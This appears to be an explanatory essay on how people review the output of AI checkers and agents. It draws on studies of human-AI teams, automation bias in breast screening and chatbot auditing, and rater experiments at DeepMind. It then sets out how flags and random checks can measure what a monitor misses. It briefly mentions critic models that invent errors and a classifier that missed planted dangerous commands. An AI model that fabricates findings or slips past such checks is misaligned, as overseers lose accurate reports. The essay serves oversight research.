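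The study also had no condition in which the audit agent looked for the 36 errors by itself. If it could have found ten alone, working with people reduced the number it found.

### Better than a person alone, worse than the better of the two

This happens often when people work with AI. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. The effects in the table are in standard deviations.

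| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments | 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.53 puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, usually outperformed the two together. That comparison is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the 2026 analysis came with a test of the AI alone. The experiments also varied widely, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

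*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial with 50 doctors in which those who could consult GPT-4 about difficult written cases had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

OpenAI met the same limit in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model it had trained to point out errors in code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The paper also notes that a critic that reports more real problems tends to make up more as well. A person can still help by rejecting the invented ones, as the participant in the DiscoveryAgent study did.

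Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation across experiments, but it suggests that the auditor should search and the reviewer should judge what it finds. This division works only if the reviewer evaluates the auditor's findings instead of simply accepting them.

### Confirming the machine's labels

Sometimes the reviewer mainly confirms the automatic labels. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) studied simple programs that label agents' traces. The agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that occasionally gave wrong results. The programs recorded whether the final answer was right, whether the agent had verified a result, and whether a wrong result had affected the answer. One author then reviewed 90 traces with the labels in view, and confirmed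 all the labels in one step for 67 of them.

This doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless. All the comparisons for the "correct answer" label came from those 67 traces and showed perfect agreement. That agreement alone couldn't show that the label was right, but two people who labelled a random sample without seeing the labels also agreed with it every time. The one-step confirmations were probably right about that label.

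The "verified" label was much worse. It matched the reviewer's judgment on 67 of 81 traces, but the reviewer thought that the agent had verified anything in only six of the 81. The published counts imply that the program labelled 16 traces as verified and was right about four of them. Most of its mistakes came from treating any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. The two people who labelled traces independently also agreed only weakly about verification (a kappa of 0.29), so it may be impossible to judge reliably from a trace.

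An experiment in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) shows deference to the AI more clearly. Seventy-one students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, once without help and once with several AI agents, including one that flagged suspected failures and another that drafted the student's report. The flagging agent flagged 275 of 310 exchanges. Students recorded the same type of failure as the agent in 264 of those 275 cases and the same severity in 222. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

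High agreement with the flags is a concern because many of them may have been wrong. By the researchers' main measure, only 51 of the 310 exchanges produced the failure the student was trying to provoke. Some of the other flags may have been correct about different failures, though a few students complained that the software flagged harmless conversations. Students rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity with AI help and 14% without it. The other agents may have contributed to this difference by helping students provoke worse failures. One student admitted not spending "much time actually thinking" about the reports when working with AI.

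### Prompts on mammograms

Radiologists have used software that flags suspicious areas for much longer than people have reviewed the work of AI agents. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* distinguishes two uses of AI in breast screening. Computer-aided detection highlights suspicious findings on a mammogram, while triage sorts whole examinations by risk of cancer.

Highlighting has an unreliable effect. *ESR Essentials*, a guide from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study in which AI support raised the share of cancers that readers detected from 83% to 86% but saved no time (149 seconds per examination with AI and 146 without).

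That small average gain can hide large losses on cases the software gets wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The readers could see the same images both times, but they apparently took a missing prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

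Wrong suggestions also mislead reviewers. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time, compared with 80% when the suggestion was correct. For the most experienced, the figures were 46% and 82%.

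Both experiments contained far more software errors than a screening clinic would see, so they are weak evidence of the total harm in practice. How much prompts help overall depends on how often the software is right. If it misses 10 of 100 cancers, a reader whose detection of those ten falls from 71% to 39% misses about three more of them. To make up for this, the prompts have to raise her detection of the other 90 by about 3.6 percentage points. If the software misses 30 cancers, she misses almost ten more, and the prompts have to raise her detection of the other 70 by nearly 14 points.

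### A second reader for the riskiest scans

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI mainly for triage. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the software sent high-risk examinations to two readers and the rest to one. It also gave the readers decision support, so they weren't working without the software's advice. Sánchez gives the results for almost 106,000 women:

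| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reading workload fell by 44%, nearly all of it from dropping second readings. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If the other 10% had two readers, the average was 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a cut of 45%.

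Several differences could explain why MASAI went so much better than the experiments with misleading prompts. MASAI's software determined how much attention each scan received, as well as where a radiologist should look. It made errors at its natural rate, and at least one radiologist read every scan, including those the software rated safe. Because the trial combined triage with decision support, it can't show how much each contributed. It also didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

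When only one person checks an agent's work, there is no second reading to drop, so the closer comparison is software that removes low-risk scans from reading altogether. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study in which a cautious threshold cut the workload by 17% and excluded 1% of the examinations with cancer. This saves much less work than MASAI did, and nobody looks at the excluded scans.

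In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. The AI could therefore add cases but couldn't lead a radiologist to dismiss one during the initial reading. The disadvantage of this design is that it doesn't reduce the amount of initial reading.

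### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's output help people and which mislead them. Their raters judged whether sentences by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence.

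Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters different amounts of help with the 280 difficult sentences. Accuracy reliably improved only when raters saw the search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

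Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right (86%), but clearly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, even though the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong.

With the evidence display and several votes per sentence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. In a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate on the difficult sentences. An employer who tests a display once, on new reviewers, could therefore keep using it after it has started to reduce accuracy.

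### What a flag should carry

A flag tells the reviewer that a step looks wrong, but it can also include enough evidence for her to judge for herself. If the flag reads "Wrong date, 94% confident", she can do little except agree or disagree. "Step 5 set the date to Wednesday; you asked for Thursday" lets her check both facts in seconds. The flag should quote the trace directly, because a summary can repeat the agent's mistake.

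The flag should also link to the exact step and to any earlier steps that led to it. Automatic checkers often point to a later symptom instead of the original error, and the auditors of the other research systems failed when the evidence was in several places. When the agent has left something out, there is no step to link to, so the flag should name the missed requirement and list where the checker looked.

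Uncertainty is harder to present. Jain and colleagues found that confidence helped them decide which sentences people should see, but didn't help when displayed beside a verdict. A checker could therefore use its confidence score to choose and rank the steps for review, and state in words what it couldn't establish, such as "no record of the hotel's distance from the meeting". Adeniji and colleagues recommend that a label also show whether the checker's question applied to the trace, whether the run was cut short, and any corrections people made.

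Some evidence supports showing the AI's reasoning. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, and in the DeepMind experiment the full output helped most when the AI was right. If a checker is almost always right about a certain kind of fault, its explanation may do more good than harm. Nobody appears to have compared these designs on agents' traces.

### Random checks of unflagged steps

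Flags, however accurate, don't help a reviewer find the errors the checker missed. In the DeepMind experiment, the published accuracies imply that the best combined system still made about 167 errors. Roughly 125 of them, or about three quarters, were among the 1,638 sentences accepted on the AI's confident verdict without human review.

Many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, so the MASAI trial could measure its misses by counting the cancers that doctors found between screenings. Somebody has to look for silent defects in an agent's work among the steps that the checker passed, because those defects may never become noticeable on their own.

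Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps a day, 20 of them faulty. The checker flags 50 steps, including 15 of the faulty ones, which leaves 5 faults among the other 950. If a reviewer who recognises every fault checks 50 random unflagged steps a day, she finds a fault about every four days. This is a slow way to catch errors, because she finds 15 faults a day in the 50 flagged steps.

The main benefit of the random checks is an estimate of how many faults the checker misses. After 20 working days she has checked 1,000 unflagged steps and found about 5 faults, which suggests that the checker misses nearly 5 a day. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 11 a day, so the checker could be missing from 9% to over 40% of all faults. The estimate is imprecise, but without the random checks she would see only 15 correct flags a day and might assume that the checker was catching nearly everything.

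She should do these checks without knowing what the checker decided. Otherwise she may treat a missing flag as reassurance, as the mammogram readers seem to have done. One way to do this is to mix unflagged steps with flagged ones and hide the flags until she has recorded her judgement. She can then read the evidence for a flag and change her mind if it persuades her. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its advice.

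Reading without flags also gives her practice. Sánchez describes four Polish clinics where doctors began using AI during colonoscopies to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study didn't randomise anyone, so the patients in the two periods may have differed, but a loss of vigilance would also produce this drop.

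The total number of faults can be estimated from two checkers' results without random checks, but only if the checkers err independently. The total is then roughly the number the first caught times the number the second caught, divided by the number both caught. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers caught 143 and the classifier caught 937, including 137 that the testers also caught. The formula gives a total of 978, which would mean that 35 dangerous commands got past both. The real number was 110, so the testers and the classifier did not err independently.
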